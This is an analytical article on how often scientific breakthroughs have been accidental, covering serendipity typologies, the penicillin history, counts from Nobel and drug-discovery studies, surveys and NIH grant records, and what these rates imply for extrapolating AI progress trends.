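# Base rates of accidental breakthroughs in science and what they imply for AI forecasting

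## What an accidental breakthrough is and what its base rate measures

An accidental discovery is a finding that the discoverer was not looking for and that began with an unplanned event or observation. X-rays and penicillin are the usual examples. The finding is also a breakthrough if later researchers or users treat it as a major advance. Sociologists, historians and scientists have estimated the share of discoveries that were accidental, and their figures range from about 8 to 70 per cent. Much of that spread comes from differences in how the studies define an accident and which discoveries they count.

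Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend a measured trend, and an unexpected discovery could in principle push progress off that trend. To allow for this, a forecaster needs to know how often such discoveries have happened, in which fields, and over how many years.

### Walpole's word and Merton's pattern

The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter of 28 January 1754, reprinted in The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016). He had read a tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity". One prince worked out that a mule blind in the right eye had travelled the road before them, because the grass had been eaten only on the left. Walpole excluded discoveries of things one was looking for, a condition that many later writers dropped.

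The word "serendipity" stayed rare for more than a century. Victorian writers discussed accidents in discovery without using it, and according to Heinze (2005) it became a topic in literary journals only from 1875. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton brought it into social science in the 1940s. Copeland (2017), in *On Serendipity in Science*, quotes his "serendipity pattern" of 1948, in which a researcher comes upon an "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" and builds or extends a theory because of it. "Strategic" means that the observation bears on theory. Serendipity now means an accident together with the skill to recognise its value, though researchers still differ on what counts.

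### Types and mechanisms

In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) made the most careful attempt to sort the cases. He spent six months in Merton's archive and collected 118 examples. For each one, he asked whether the researcher was working on a defined problem and what kind of problem the finding went on to solve. The answers give four types, which he named after Walpole, Merton, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

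| Type | Defined problem? | What the finding solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Investigators checking whether a mustard gas explosion in 1943 was an enemy attack noticed that soldiers' white blood cell counts were falling, which led to modern chemotherapy |
| Mertonian | Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear, after ten years of trying to make rubber withstand heat, accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
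| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | Wells saw a man under laughing gas injure his leg without feeling pain, and began to use the gas as an anaesthetic |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that came up later | Benedictus dropped a flask and saw that a dried film held the pieces together; he later heard of injuries from flying glass in car accidents, and made safety glass |

Merton thought Walpole's condition too strict, since accidents also help people find what they are looking for. The chemist Royston Roberts called such cases "pseudo-serendipity" in 1989, and *The Structure of Serendipity* (de Rond and Thietart, 2005) applies the label to the discovery of DNA's structure. James Watson and Francis Crick were looking for that structure from the start, but they happened to share an office with a crystallographer, Jerry Donohue, who told them that the textbooks drew some of the molecule's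 components in an improbable form. Watson found the correct pairing the next morning. The paper also includes the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, although Kary Mullis arrived at it by combining known techniques in his head while driving, and hardly any accident was involved. Neither result was itself an accidental discovery in the strict sense, so a study that counts such cases will report a higher share of accidental discoveries than one that follows Walpole.

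How a discovery is classified also depends on the period studied. As Yaqub points out, Goodyear's discovery looks Bushian if only the moment by the stove is considered. Including his ten years of failed attempts makes it Mertonian.

Yaqub's four mechanisms describe how an accident becomes a finding. In theory-led cases, an observation stands out because theory predicted something else, as when experimenters who expected uranium to yield radium found nuclear fission. Observer-led cases depend on a person's habits, training or instruments, as when a nurse noticed that jaundiced babies near a sunny window recovered faster. Error-borne cases result from spills, contamination or forgotten samples. For example, Barry Marshall's cultures of stomach bacteria grew only when the plates stayed in the incubator over an Easter weekend, for five days instead of the usual two. Network-emergent cases depend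 on contact between people. The radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson could not explain the stray signal in their antenna until they contacted physicists.

Yaqub considers each mechanism necessary to some degree and none likely to be enough alone, so cases can be sorted roughly by type for counting, but not by mechanism. The collection gives no base rate, however, because it includes only cases that someone had already called serendipitous. Yaqub required only that the stories be plausible, and Merton suspected that many of them were exaggerated or apocryphal.

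### Penicillin: accident, skill and plan

By 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, knew what it looked like when a substance dissolved bacteria on a culture plate. In 1922 he had described lysozyme, an enzyme in tears and egg white, which he had come across after culturing mucus from his own nose during a cold. Lysozyme worked best on microbes that do not infect people, but he remembered the techniques he had developed for it. In the summer of 1928 he left some plates of staphylococci, a common disease-causing bacterium, on his bench and went on holiday. A mould settled on one of them, and after his return he noticed that the bacterial colonies near it had turned translucent. In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, Fleming (1945) described this as a chance observation during work that had "nothing to do with antagonism, or moulds, or antiseptics, or antibiotics".

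The accident may have been less likely than Fleming knew. Penicillin prevents bacteria from building cell walls as they grow and does almost nothing to a mature colony, so a mould that landed on a plate of mature colonies should have had no visible effect. Blake's *The Penicillin Myth* recounts that several scientists tried to repeat the observation and failed. Ronald Hare, a bacteriologist who had started his career in Fleming's department, succeeded in the 1960s. He put the mould and the bacteria on the plate together, left it out of the incubator and kept the room below 20°C for four or five days, which gave the mould a head start. Weather records show that a heatwave ended on 28 July 1928 and that about nine cool days followed, just as Fleming went away. If Hare was right, the discovery required an unincubated plate, a cold week at the right moment and an unusual mould, which probably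 came from a mycology laboratory one floor down.

Robert Root-Bernstein, a physiologist, proposed a simpler account in 1989. Fleming's notebook has no entry on the mould until 30 October, almost two months after he is supposed to have seen the plate, and that entry records a designed experiment. Root-Bernstein suggests that Fleming was routinely testing whatever he had available for lysozyme, and tested the mould in the same way. Blake prefers this account because it requires far less luck. It contradicts Fleming's lecture, but he gave that lecture seventeen years after the events, and no document from September 1928 survives to settle the matter.

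The dispute has little effect on the classification, because the discovery of penicillin is Walpolian whether Fleming was studying staphylococci or looking for lysozyme. It could be called Mertonian only if his aim is described more broadly, as a search for anything that kills bacteria. Yaqub lists penicillin among the error-borne cases and doesn't assign it a type.

What Fleming did next took skill. He grew the mould in pure culture, streaked different bacteria towards it to see which ones it stopped, and found that the crude fluid still held back staphylococci after a thousandfold dilution. He also showed that it was no more toxic to human white blood cells than the growth medium alone. "My only merit is that I did not neglect the observation," he said in the lecture. Other people had made similar observations and got less from them. Joseph Lister, William Roberts, John Tyndall and Louis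 Pasteur saw moulds hold back bacteria in the 1870s, de Rond and Thietart report, and a French medical student, Ernest Duchesne, had tested a mould-based treatment on animals by 1897. Fleming himself got no further than the crude fluid because he and his colleagues were not chemists and could not concentrate the unstable substance. His 1929 paper drew little attention.

The usable drug came out of a planned programme at Oxford. Rowe's case study dates its start to 1938, when the pathologist Howard Florey and the biochemist Ernst Chain began to investigate a selection of antibacterial compounds. World History Encyclopedia's *Discovery of Penicillin* dates the decisive animal test to May 1940. The team injected eight mice with streptococci and gave penicillin to four, and by morning only the four treated mice were alive (Gaynes, 2017, *The Discovery of Penicillin*). The team was lucky too,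 because penicillin is toxic to guinea pigs and a test on them could have ended the project.

Mass production was an American effort. Researchers in Peoria, Illinois, fed the mould on corn steep liquor, a waste product of making starch, and drug companies learned to grow it in deep, stirred tanks. In 1941 the United States did not have enough penicillin for a single patient. By September 1943, Gaynes writes, it had enough for the Allied armed forces. One of the strains that made this possible came from a mouldy cantaloupe in a market and yielded about six times as much as Fleming's. The find was lucky, but people were already sending the laboratory samples from far away in the hope of finding a more productive strain.

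Florey (1945), in his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin*, argued that decades of observations had led to so little because nobody had combined good bacteriology with good chemistry. He had an interest in stressing his team's contribution, but the long list of earlier observations supports him. If the accident had been the rare part, one of those observations would probably have led to a drug. Anyone counting accidental breakthroughs also has to decide whether to date this one to the observation in 1928, the proof in mice in 1940 or the large supply in 1943.

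### Unplanned, unforeseen and abrupt

Writers on accidental discovery often conflate three questions: whether the discoverer planned the finding, whether outside forecasters foresaw it, and whether it made performance jump. A forecast surprise is an outcome to which informed forecasters had given a low probability. A discontinuity is a jump in performance equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. A few cases show that the same discovery can get different answers to these questions.

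- Jocelyn Bell came upon pulsars through an odd trace from a radio telescope, but the astronomers Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky had predicted them three decades earlier.
- Marshall set out deliberately to grow bacteria from the stomach, at a time when specialists believed that none could live there.
- Penicillin began with an accident, yet American deaths from syphilis, which it cures, show no discontinuity.
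- Nuclear weapons came from a planned programme, and they raised the explosive power of a given weight of bomb abruptly and enormously.

Another category is the unplanned result, which answers a question outside the project's original aims, whether or not an accident was involved. Grant records often show such results, and not all of them are lucky accidents. Surprises and discontinuities matter more to a forecaster than what the discoverer intended. Even a high rate of accidents would not show that trends are unreliable unless the accidents also changed the quantity being tracked.

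### Base rates, reference classes and trends

A base rate is how often something happens in a defined group of cases or a defined period. The reference class is the group of past cases a forecaster takes the rate from. Penicillin belongs to several reference classes, including antibiotics, drugs in general, Nobel Prize discoveries, and all of twentieth-century science. Each would give a different rate of accidental discoveries, and there is no rule for choosing the right one for a discovery in AI.

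Trend extrapolation assumes that a measured quantity will keep changing as it has in the past. If the cost of some operation has halved every two years, the forecaster expects it to halve again in the next two. The method needs no theory of where the improvements come from. The trend already includes the effects of accidents that happened during the measured period, so a forecaster who adds a full allowance for accidents will count some of them twice.

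Nearly all published base rates for accidental discovery are shares. *Serendipity in Scientific Research* (Ross, Copeland and Firestein, 2024) cites 8.3 per cent from scientists' commentaries on their own highly cited papers, 17 per cent from a survey of more than 3,000 researchers, and up to 33 per cent from other reports. These figures do not conflict, because they use different reference classes. They are all biased, however, because people tell a story of serendipity only if it ended well, which Ross and colleagues compare to publication bias.

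Copeland makes a related point with a case that Bernard Barber and Renée Fox described in 1958. Two scientists independently noticed that their experimental rabbits' ears had gone floppy. Both found it curious, but only one investigated far enough to discover what the enzyme papain does to ear cartilage. A count of accidental discoveries includes only him, so it cannot measure how often an accident leads to a discovery.

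### From a share to a yearly rate

To forecast accidental breakthroughs by a certain date, a forecaster needs their yearly rate as well as their share of all breakthroughs. Suppose a field produced ten breakthroughs in forty years, two of them accidental. The accidental share is 20 per cent, and the rate is 0.05 accidental breakthroughs a year. A busier field with forty breakthroughs in the same period, eight of them accidental, has the same share but four times the rate. A forecaster can convert the share to a rate by multiplying it by the total number of breakthroughs per year, but studies of accidental discovery rarely report that number.

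The simplest way to turn a rate into a probability is a Poisson process, a model in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. Divide a period of t years into n very short slices. Each slice has a chance of about rate × t / n of containing an event, so the chance that all of them stay empty is (1 − rate × t / n) to the power n. As the slices shrink, this approaches exp(−rate × t). The chance of at least one event is what remains:

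1 − exp(−rate × t)

Over ten years, rate × t is 0.5 for the quieter field, so its chance of at least one accidental breakthrough is about 39 per cent. For the busier field the chance is about 86 per cent, although both have the same 20 per cent share. In this model, past gaps don't change future chances, so if the quieter field goes ten years without an accidental breakthrough, its chance for the next ten is still 39 per cent.

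Both assumptions are doubtful for science. Yaqub traces a chain of lucky finds from quinine through coal tar dyes and the staining of bacteria to lysozyme and penicillin, in which one discovery put people in a position to notice the next. Events that trigger each other come in clusters, so for the same long-run average, a given decade is less likely than the formula implies to contain any event and more likely to contain several. A rate that changes over time is easier to handle, because the forecaster can add up the expected number of events year by year and use the total in place of rate × t. If the rate in the quieter field doubled halfway through the decade, the total would be 0.75 and the chance about 53 per cent.

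## Accidents in histories of major discoveries

Most researchers who count accidents in the history of science start with a list of successful discoveries and check each one for signs of an accident. Campanario did this in 1996 with Citation Classics commentaries, essays in which scientists look back on their own highly cited papers. Bornmann (2014) reports the result in *Measuring impact in research evaluations*. Krauss (2026) used all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize from 1901 to 2022 in *Predictable serendipity*. According to *Serendipity Revisited* (2026), a blog summary of the study, the sample also includes landmark discoveries from textbooks and "top 100" lists of great scientists. Simonton (2021) cites a figure originally from a 2012 chapter by Paul Thagard in *Scientific Creativity*. In *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery*, Schindler (2025) counted surprises rather than accidents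 among the discoveries that won the Nobel Prize in Physics from 1972 to 2024.

| Count | Sample | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campanario | 205 commentaries on highly cited papers | The author mentions some kind of serendipity | 17 (8.3%) |
| Krauss | Over 750 major discoveries | Someone reported a serendipitous moment | About one in six |
| Thagard, cited by Simonton | 100 breakthrough discoveries | The discovery relied on chance in some significant way | About 25% |
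| Schindler | 33 discoveries of new kinds of thing, or new properties, in physics | Scientists observed it before they could explain it, and it surprised them | 19 (58%) |

Sampling error explains little of this spread. If Campanario's commentaries were a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 5 to 13 per cent, below one in six. The researchers studied different discoveries and used different criteria for what to count.

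### How the tests differ

Campanario's test counts a discovery as involving luck only if its author mentioned luck, so it misses any accident that the author forgot or thought too minor for a short essay. It would also count minor luck, such as a lucky meeting that saved a few months. Ross and colleagues say the 17 authors attributed their discoveries to serendipity, but Campanario, as quoted by Bornmann, wrote only that they "mention some kind of serendipity in performing the research".

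A highly cited paper is not always a breakthrough, and some breakthroughs take decades to collect citations. Bornmann gives the example of William Shockley and Hans Queisser's 1961 paper on the maximum efficiency of solar cells, which researchers cited little until work on solar power expanded. In two studies of scientific revolutions, he and Werner Marx found several publications that proved important but had few citations.

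One in six of Krauss's discoveries is about 125 cases. An accident behind a Nobel-winning discovery has more chances to come to light than one behind an ordinary highly cited paper, because people write lectures, biographies and histories about Nobel-winning discoveries. That may account for much of the difference from Campanario's figure. A "serendipitous moment" can also occur at any stage of the work, so some of the 125 would not count as accidental discoveries in the strict sense.

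Thagard was not mainly counting accidents. He analysed 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions, and Simonton uses the results as evidence that every one of them combined earlier ideas. The 25 per cent applies to the discoveries, not the inventions, so it represents about 25 cases. Reliance on chance "in some significant way" is a broad test, and Simonton's own theory shows how much it can include. He scores the creativity of an idea as

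c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where p is the probability that the scientist comes up with the idea at the outset, u is how useful it proves, and v is how much the scientist already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. An expert applying a familiar method has p and v close to 1, so c is close to 0. In a serendipitous discovery p and v are both exactly 0, which leaves c equal to u. Simonton puts Archimedes in this class along with Fleming, although Archimedes was trying to work out whether a crown was pure gold. Walpole would have accepted only Fleming. If Thagard was equally inclusive, his 25 per cent contains cases that a strict count would leave out.

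Schindler's figure is the highest because it counts surprises, which are more common than accidents. The Nobel committee explains each prize, or each half of a divided prize, in a short phrase. Schindler found 71 of these phrases and kept the 33 that were for discovering a new kind of thing in nature or a new property of one. Theorists had predicted 14 of these discoveries. In the other 19, observation came first, and the committee's documents describe all 19 as surprising. A second coder checked the descriptions and agreed closely.

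Several of the 19 were surprises within carefully planned work. Raymond Davis set out to measure neutrinos from the Sun and found far fewer than John Bahcall's models predicted. His experiment had worked correctly, and physicists later explained the shortfall by showing that neutrinos change type on the way. In 1968, experimenters at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center unexpectedly saw a pattern that gave the first good evidence for quarks. James Bjorken had predicted the pattern a year earlier, but his theory had not guided their work.

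The figure also depends on the denominator. Of the 71 phrases, 27 honoured instruments and techniques and 11 honoured general theory or modelling. The 19 surprises are 58 per cent of the discoveries of new kinds or properties but only 27 per cent of all the achievements. The higher figure is the better guide to how often physics departs from what theorists expect, and the lower one to how often prize-winning advances of every sort are surprises. Some of the instruments, however, may have had surprising origins that Schindler did not examine.

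### Drugs

Drug development is unusually well documented, and researchers have counted its accidents separately. *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* (López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues, 2025) cites one of two 2012 papers by Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues for the finding that serendipity had a positive influence on the development of 24 per cent of all marketed drugs. Ross and colleagues cite the other, on cancer drugs, for a figure as high as 33 per cent. "Positive influence" could cover anything from pure luck to a planned discovery that luck helped along.

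López-Muñoz and colleagues tried to be more exact. They split the history of each of 20 antidepressants introduced since the 1980s into a first finding, usually about what the compound does, and a later one, usually that it helps patients. They then used the original papers, company documents and interviews to judge whether each finding was accidental, and sorted the drugs into the four possible patterns.

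| Pattern | First finding | Later finding | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Accidental | Accidental | None |
| II | Accidental | Planned | Moclobemide |
| III | Planned | Accidental | Esketamine |
| IV | Planned | Planned | Fluoxetine, citalopram, paroxetine, sertraline, fluvoxamine, escitalopram, bupropion, venlafaxine, milnacipran, duloxetine, desvenlafaxine, levomilnacipran, reboxetine, mirtazapine, agomelatine, tianeptine, vortioxetine, vilazodone |

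Pierre-Charles Wyss first made moclobemide in Basel in 1972 while looking for drugs that lower blood lipids. It failed at that, but tests in rats showed that it blocked monoamine oxidase, an enzyme that some older antidepressants also block. Researchers then deliberately developed it as an antidepressant. Esketamine is one of the two mirror-image forms of ketamine, which chemists made in 1962 and doctors used as an anaesthetic from 1970. People who took ketamine recreationally turned out to have fewer symptoms of depression. A pilot trial in 2000 confirmed the effect, and regulators approved esketamine for resistant depression in 2019.

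Fluoxetine (Prozac) was one of the planned cases. A team at Eli Lilly wanted a compound that would keep serotonin active between nerve cells without the heart problems of earlier antidepressants. The researchers knew that some antihistamines had a related effect, so they made a series of 55 similar compounds, and in 1972 they identified fluoxetine as the most potent and selective. Chance may still have had a small part, since a visiting scientist's 1971 lecture on a laboratory technique influenced the work, and a researcher using Thagard's test might have hesitated over how to classify the discovery.

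Pattern I is rare partly because of how the scheme classifies discoveries. Once someone notices by accident that a compound has an interesting effect, the obvious next step is a planned trial, which makes the case pattern II. López-Muñoz and colleagues point out that other writers treat the accident and the trial as one discovery and call it serendipitous. Doctors also have less chance to notice something odd now that drug companies design compounds for known targets, researchers spend less time watching patients, and double-blind trials are the main way to show that a drug works. The psychiatrist Donald Klein partly blamed the loss of serendipity for the shortage of new ideas in psychiatric drugs.

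Two of the 20 drugs, or 10 per cent, were discovered by accident, but most of the 20 are variations on existing drugs. López-Muñoz and colleagues group them into nine families, and the two accidental drugs, moclobemide and esketamine, are each the prototype of a family. The accidental share of families is therefore two in nine, or 22 per cent. The numbers are tiny, but the difference makes sense if accidents are more likely to open a new line of work than to refine an old one. This also fits the group's earlier finding that accidents led to most of the psychiatric drugs of the 1950s, including the first antidepressants. Attempts to explain why those drugs worked produced the theories that chemists later used to design most of the planned ones. Most of pattern IV would therefore count as accidental if it included every drug that descended from an original accident.

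### New tools and the timing of accidents

Krauss accepts that about one in six major discoveries had a serendipitous moment but argues that chance explains little about them. Scientists cannot know in advance everything a new instrument will show, so its first user may see something nobody was looking for, as when an improved microscope revealed cells or a discharge tube revealed X-rays. Others with the same tool could have made the same finding, so luck mostly determines who makes it and when. On this view, forecasters can expect a powerful new tool to lead to discoveries even if they cannot predict which ones.

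In *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* (2026), a book that develops the argument, Krauss puts the average gap between a new tool and the major discovery it made possible at 30 years in the 1800s, 21 in the first half of the twentieth century, 10 in the second half and 6 most recently. Serendipitous discoveries most often came from tools that extend vision, followed by tools that separate substances, such as chromatography.

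Schindler's results give some independent support to the idea that tools set the pace of discovery. For physics discoveries that theorists had predicted, the median wait between prediction and observation was 38 years. Schindler suggests that the necessary experiments were hard to build, as with the Higgs boson, which had to wait for the Large Hadron Collider. When observation came first, a correct explanation followed after a median of one year.

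Krauss finds that every paper reporting a major discovery relied on a new method or tool, but this does not show that a new tool is likely to produce a breakthrough. The finding gives the probability of a new tool given a discovery, while a forecaster needs the probability of a discovery given a new tool. Suppose 100 tools led to breakthroughs over some period. If scientists built 200 tools in that time, a new one had an even chance of leading to one, and if they built 10,000, the chance was 1 per cent. The discoveries would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a count of the tools that led to nothing, which is unknown. Krauss also studied 149 methods, but all of them had won Nobel Prizes, so that sample excludes the failures too.

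The same finding weakens the link between new tools and accidents in particular. If every major discovery relied on a new tool, so did the five in six with no reported serendipitous moment. New tools make both planned and accidental discoveries possible, so they cannot explain why a given discovery was accidental.

A delay of 30 years is hardly "soon", so the claim fits recent science better than nineteenth-century science. Part of the fall in the gap between tool and discovery may be an artefact. If Krauss sorted the gaps by the date of the tool, a tool from 2005 could appear only if it had already led to a discovery, and tools that won't lead to one until 2040 would be missing. The average gap for recent tools would then be too short even if the true gap had not changed.

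Forecasters can still use a more modest claim. Accidental discoveries should be more frequent in the years after a field gets powerful new equipment, because a discovery that needs a certain instrument cannot happen before the instrument exists. Estimating how much more frequent would require the missing count of failures.

### Which way the biases push

All these counts leave out the accidents that led nowhere. This omission does not affect estimates of the share of major discoveries that began by accident, but it can inflate estimates of the chance that an odd observation leads to a major discovery. Suppose scientists in a field make 1,000 odd observations in a decade, 10 of these lead to major discoveries, and planned work produces another 40. Accidents then account for 20 per cent of the major discoveries, whether or not anyone recorded the other 990 observations. Each odd observation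 had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a major discovery, but someone who reads only the success stories could easily think the chance was far higher.

Retelling raises the share of discoveries that appear accidental. A lucky accident makes a good story, and a discovery with a good story is more likely to get into a textbook or a "top 100" list, the kind of source that supplied the non-Nobel part of Krauss's sample. Retelling also leaves out details that make the accident look less remarkable. Before Fleming's discovery, Lister and others had already seen that moulds could act against bacteria, and according to *The virtue of innovation*, a book with a 60-page section on how microbes hold back bacteria had just come out. Yet Simonton gives Fleming a v of 0 on the ground that nobody then knew moulds could do this. The accident could still be real, since Fleming may not have had any of this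 in mind. Simonton's other example, Archimedes in his bath, is weaker still, since Ross and colleagues call the story apocryphal.

The way scientists assign credit has the opposite effect. Bornmann notes that credit for a discovery often goes to the person who ties the evidence together rather than the one who supplied a crucial observation. If that observation was an accident, it may disappear from the history along with the person who made it.

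Nobel Prizes also come later for surprising discoveries. Schindler found that the median wait was 15.5 years for discoveries in which observation came first, counted from when physicists could explain them, and 7 years for predicted discoveries, counted from the observation. A list of prizes that ends in 2022 therefore probably omits a larger share of recent surprises than of recent predicted discoveries. This would lower the list's accidental share for the last couple of decades and could make recent science look more predictable than it is.

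Scientific papers probably leave out more accidents than either of these. Ross and colleagues describe papers as rational reconstructions, in which scientists give the reasoning that supports a result but omit the spill or wrong setting that led to it. The same scientists often mention the accident later, in a lecture or memoir. A count based on papers will therefore be too low, while one based on memoirs will recover some of the missing accidents but also include embellished ones. López-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on what the discoverers chose to say in articles and memoirs, and they also used documents from the companies that sell the drugs. Some of the 18 drugs they classed as fully planned may have begun with an accident that nobody recorded.

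No one has measured how much these errors cancel out. Doing so would require comparing published accounts of discoveries with records made before the outcome was known, such as laboratory notebooks and grant applications.

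## Departures from plan in surveys, grant records and laboratories

Histories of major discoveries leave out the ordinary research around them. Other researchers have studied this ordinary research directly, by asking scientists how a particular paper came about, comparing grants with the papers they paid for, or recording laboratory meetings. Most of their rates are higher than those from the histories, and some exceed 70 per cent, mainly because these researchers usually counted unplanned results or surprises, which can occur without an accident.

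### Answers to questions nobody had posed

Between December 2009 and early 2011, researchers from Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy and the Georgia Institute of Technology asked scientists in Japan and the United States about one published paper each. The papers had entered Web of Science, a large database of journal articles, between 2001 and 2006. About 2,100 scientists in Japan and 2,300 in the US replied, response rates of 27 and 26 per cent. About a third of the replies concerned papers among the 1 per cent most cited in their field and year, and the rest ordinary papers picked at random.

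Nagaoka, Igami and colleagues (2011), in *Knowledge creation process in science*, report how far each project departed from its plan.

| Share of papers | US, top-cited | US, ordinary | Japan, top-cited | Japan, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered a question not originally posed | 49% | 42% | 75% | 65% |
| Main result more significant than expected | 72% | 59% | 69% | 51% |
| Research process "quite different" from the plan | 7% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
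| Process and main result both as expected | 14% | 17% | 11% | 17% |

The researchers called the first row serendipity, a definition they took from Stephan, who separates the unexpected from the accidental. Her example is Pasteur, who discovered bacteria while trying to solve the problems of the French wine industry, which she considers unexpected but hardly an accident. The first row therefore gives a rate of unplanned results, an unknown fraction of which began with an accident.

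The form may also have encouraged people to say yes. Respondents were asked whether their research had "found the answers to questions not originally posed", and a note in brackets equated this with serendipity, which many scientists would be pleased to claim. A project that lasts several years will usually raise some new questions, so a yes could mean very little. The scientists were also recalling work from at least three, and sometimes ten, years earlier.

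Japan's figures are higher mainly because Japanese scientists could count any of a paper's results that answered a question not originally posed, while American scientists could count only the main result. In a follow-up survey in Japan, the researchers counted only main results, and only when the scientist had recognised the serendipity during the research. The rate fell to 40 per cent, close to the American one.

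The rest of the table suggests that departures from plan were typically modest. Only 7 per cent of the top-cited American papers came from a process quite different from the plan, so most of the 49 per cent must have come from projects that at least partly followed their plans. Unplanned results became more common as projects moved further from their plans, rising by around 30 percentage points in Japan, and by more in the US, between the two ends of a five-point scale.

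Projects that departed from their plan were also more likely to exceed expectations. Among top-cited American papers, the main result exceeded expectations in 78 per cent of projects that departed from their plan and 63 per cent of those that kept to it. In Japan the figures were 76 and 50 per cent. Nagaoka and colleagues conclude that an uncertain process is an important source of novelty. However, their sample contains only published papers, so it omits projects that departed from their plan and produced no paper. Respondents with top-cited papers also knew when surveyed that their papers had done well, so they may have remembered their original expectations as lower than they were.

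### The figures for computer science and mathematics

Computer science and mathematics, which the researchers treated as one field, had the highest American rates of unplanned results, at 67 per cent for top-cited papers and 58 per cent for ordinary ones. This gives AI forecasters only thin evidence that the field is unusually hard to plan, because just 39 American scientists in the field replied about a top-cited paper. If they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the top-cited rate would run from about 52 to 82 per cent.

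In Japan, by contrast, the combined field of computer science and mathematics had rates of 69 and 61 per cent, below the national averages of 75 and 65. None of the Japanese scientists with a top-cited paper in the field described a process quite different from the plan, but only 16 of them replied. The 58 per cent for ordinary American papers is more reliable because it comes from about 90 replies, but it covers papers from the early 2000s and does not separate proofs from programs.

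### A lower rate from another survey

Ross and colleagues cite a 2016 survey that put the rate of serendipitous discovery at 17 per cent, about a third of the American figure for top-cited papers. They credit the number to *Tales of the Unexpected* (Herbert, Plume and colleagues, 2022), a report from the publisher Elsevier, but don't give the survey question or say whether the 17 per cent is a share of researchers or of discoveries. If the question simply used the word "serendipity", respondents may have thought of lucky accidents and left out results that came from following up a new question. That would account for much of the gap.

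Rachel Herbert writes in *How to enhance your chances of serendipitous research discoveries*, an Elsevier-sponsored article in Times Higher Education, that some observers attribute up to 50 per cent of scientific discoveries to serendipity. She does not name the observers or define a discovery, so the figure cannot be used as a base rate.

### Who manages the project

In *Management of Science, Serendipity, and Research Performance* (2013), Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu used the Japanese and American survey to test whether scientists who notice something odd can change the plan more easily when they also manage the project. They expected that scientists who had to persuade a separate manager would follow up such observations less often.

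Scientists with a leading role in management were about 8 percentage points more likely to report an unplanned result. There is weak evidence that this advantage shrank by about 0.8 points for each additional person on the project, which would eliminate it at around nine people. Scientists who valued contact with people of different skills were 11 points more likely to report an unplanned result, and those who had built a research community beyond their own laboratory were 9 points more likely.

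Separating management from research was associated with more published papers in projects of about ten people or more, by the paper's estimates. Murayama and colleagues see a trade-off between productivity and serendipity. They suggest that under an efficient manager, Fleming might have published more on his original topic but never followed up the mould.

These are correlations, and the people who judged whether a result was unplanned had often led the project. The analysis also pools the two countries, although their answers covered different things. After adjustment for other factors, American respondents were 31 points less likely to report an unplanned result, and most of that difference probably comes from the wording.

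For forecasting, it matters more whether unplanned results are the important ones. In a simple regression, unplanned results had no significant link to citations. Murayama and colleagues argue that this comparison is misleading, because scientists pursue an unexpected finding only if they already think it valuable. So they used an instrumental-variable model, which uses only the variation in unplanned results that comes from outside factors, in this case contact with people with different skills and contact with visiting or postdoctoral researchers.

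In that model, papers with an unplanned result received about four times as many citations as others, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 1.2 to 14 times. The method also works only if these contacts affect citations solely through unplanned results. That is hard to believe, since a colleague with different skills can also improve a paper that goes to plan. The survey gives no good reason to think that unplanned results are much more important than planned ones.

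### Grants and the papers they paid for

Grant descriptions don't rely on memory, because applicants write them before the results are known. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), by Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, compares descriptions of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with later papers. The NIH is the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, and people have argued since the 1940s over whether it can aim its money at particular diseases. Vannevar Bush wrote that medical progress often comes from "remote and unexpected sources", while patient groups and some members of Congress have pressed for more targeted funding.

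Since 2008 the NIH has labelled its grants with categories for diseases, conditions and research areas. A grant in the study had about six labels on average. The agency does not label the resulting papers, so the researchers trained a classifier to do it:

1. They took the abstracts of NIH grants, together with the agency's own labels, and set aside a tenth of them for testing.
2. They gave each word in an abstract a weight, which was high if the word was frequent in that abstract but rare in others.
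3. For each category, the program learned which weighted words separated the grants with that label from the grants without it.
4. They compared 11 algorithms on the abstracts they had set aside and kept the best one. Its labels overlapped with the agency's by 80 per cent, counting the labels on both lists as a share of those on either.
5. They ran this classifier on the abstracts of the papers and called a paper's category "unexpected" if its grant did not have it.

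The data covered 90,962 grants and about 716,000 different papers. Many papers credit more than one grant, so there are about 1.25 million pairs of a grant and a paper.

To check the method, the researchers picked 40 disease-related grants at random and one paper from each. They shuffled the abstracts, and two experts independently assigned each one to a disease in a standard medical classification. One grant and one paper fitted no disease, which left 38 pairs. The classifier had found an unexpected disease category in 19 pairs, and the experts agreed with it on 18 of them. It had found none in the other 19, and the experts disagreed with it on 4 of those. The classifier and the experts agreed on 33 of the 38 pairs, or 87 per cent. This supports the method, but the sample is small and contains no grants outside disease research.

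Across all the pairs, 70 per cent of papers had at least one unexpected category. Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", so the researchers also merged similar ones into 32 groups, and the share fell to 58 per cent. They then estimated how many of the unexpected categories were classifier errors and removed that many at random, which lowered the two figures to 66 and 55 per cent. They did not correct for categories the classifier had missed.

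### Why an unexpected category is not an accident

A paper counts towards the 70 per cent if it has even one unexpected label. Suppose a paper has five labels, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of being absent from the grant. The chance of at least one unexpected label is then 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, even though four-fifths of all labels match. In the data, 40 per cent of an average paper's labels were unexpected, or 33 per cent after merging. Only 13 per cent of papers shared no label with their grant, or 11 per cent after merging. These last two figures are the better measure of how often research misses its target entirely.

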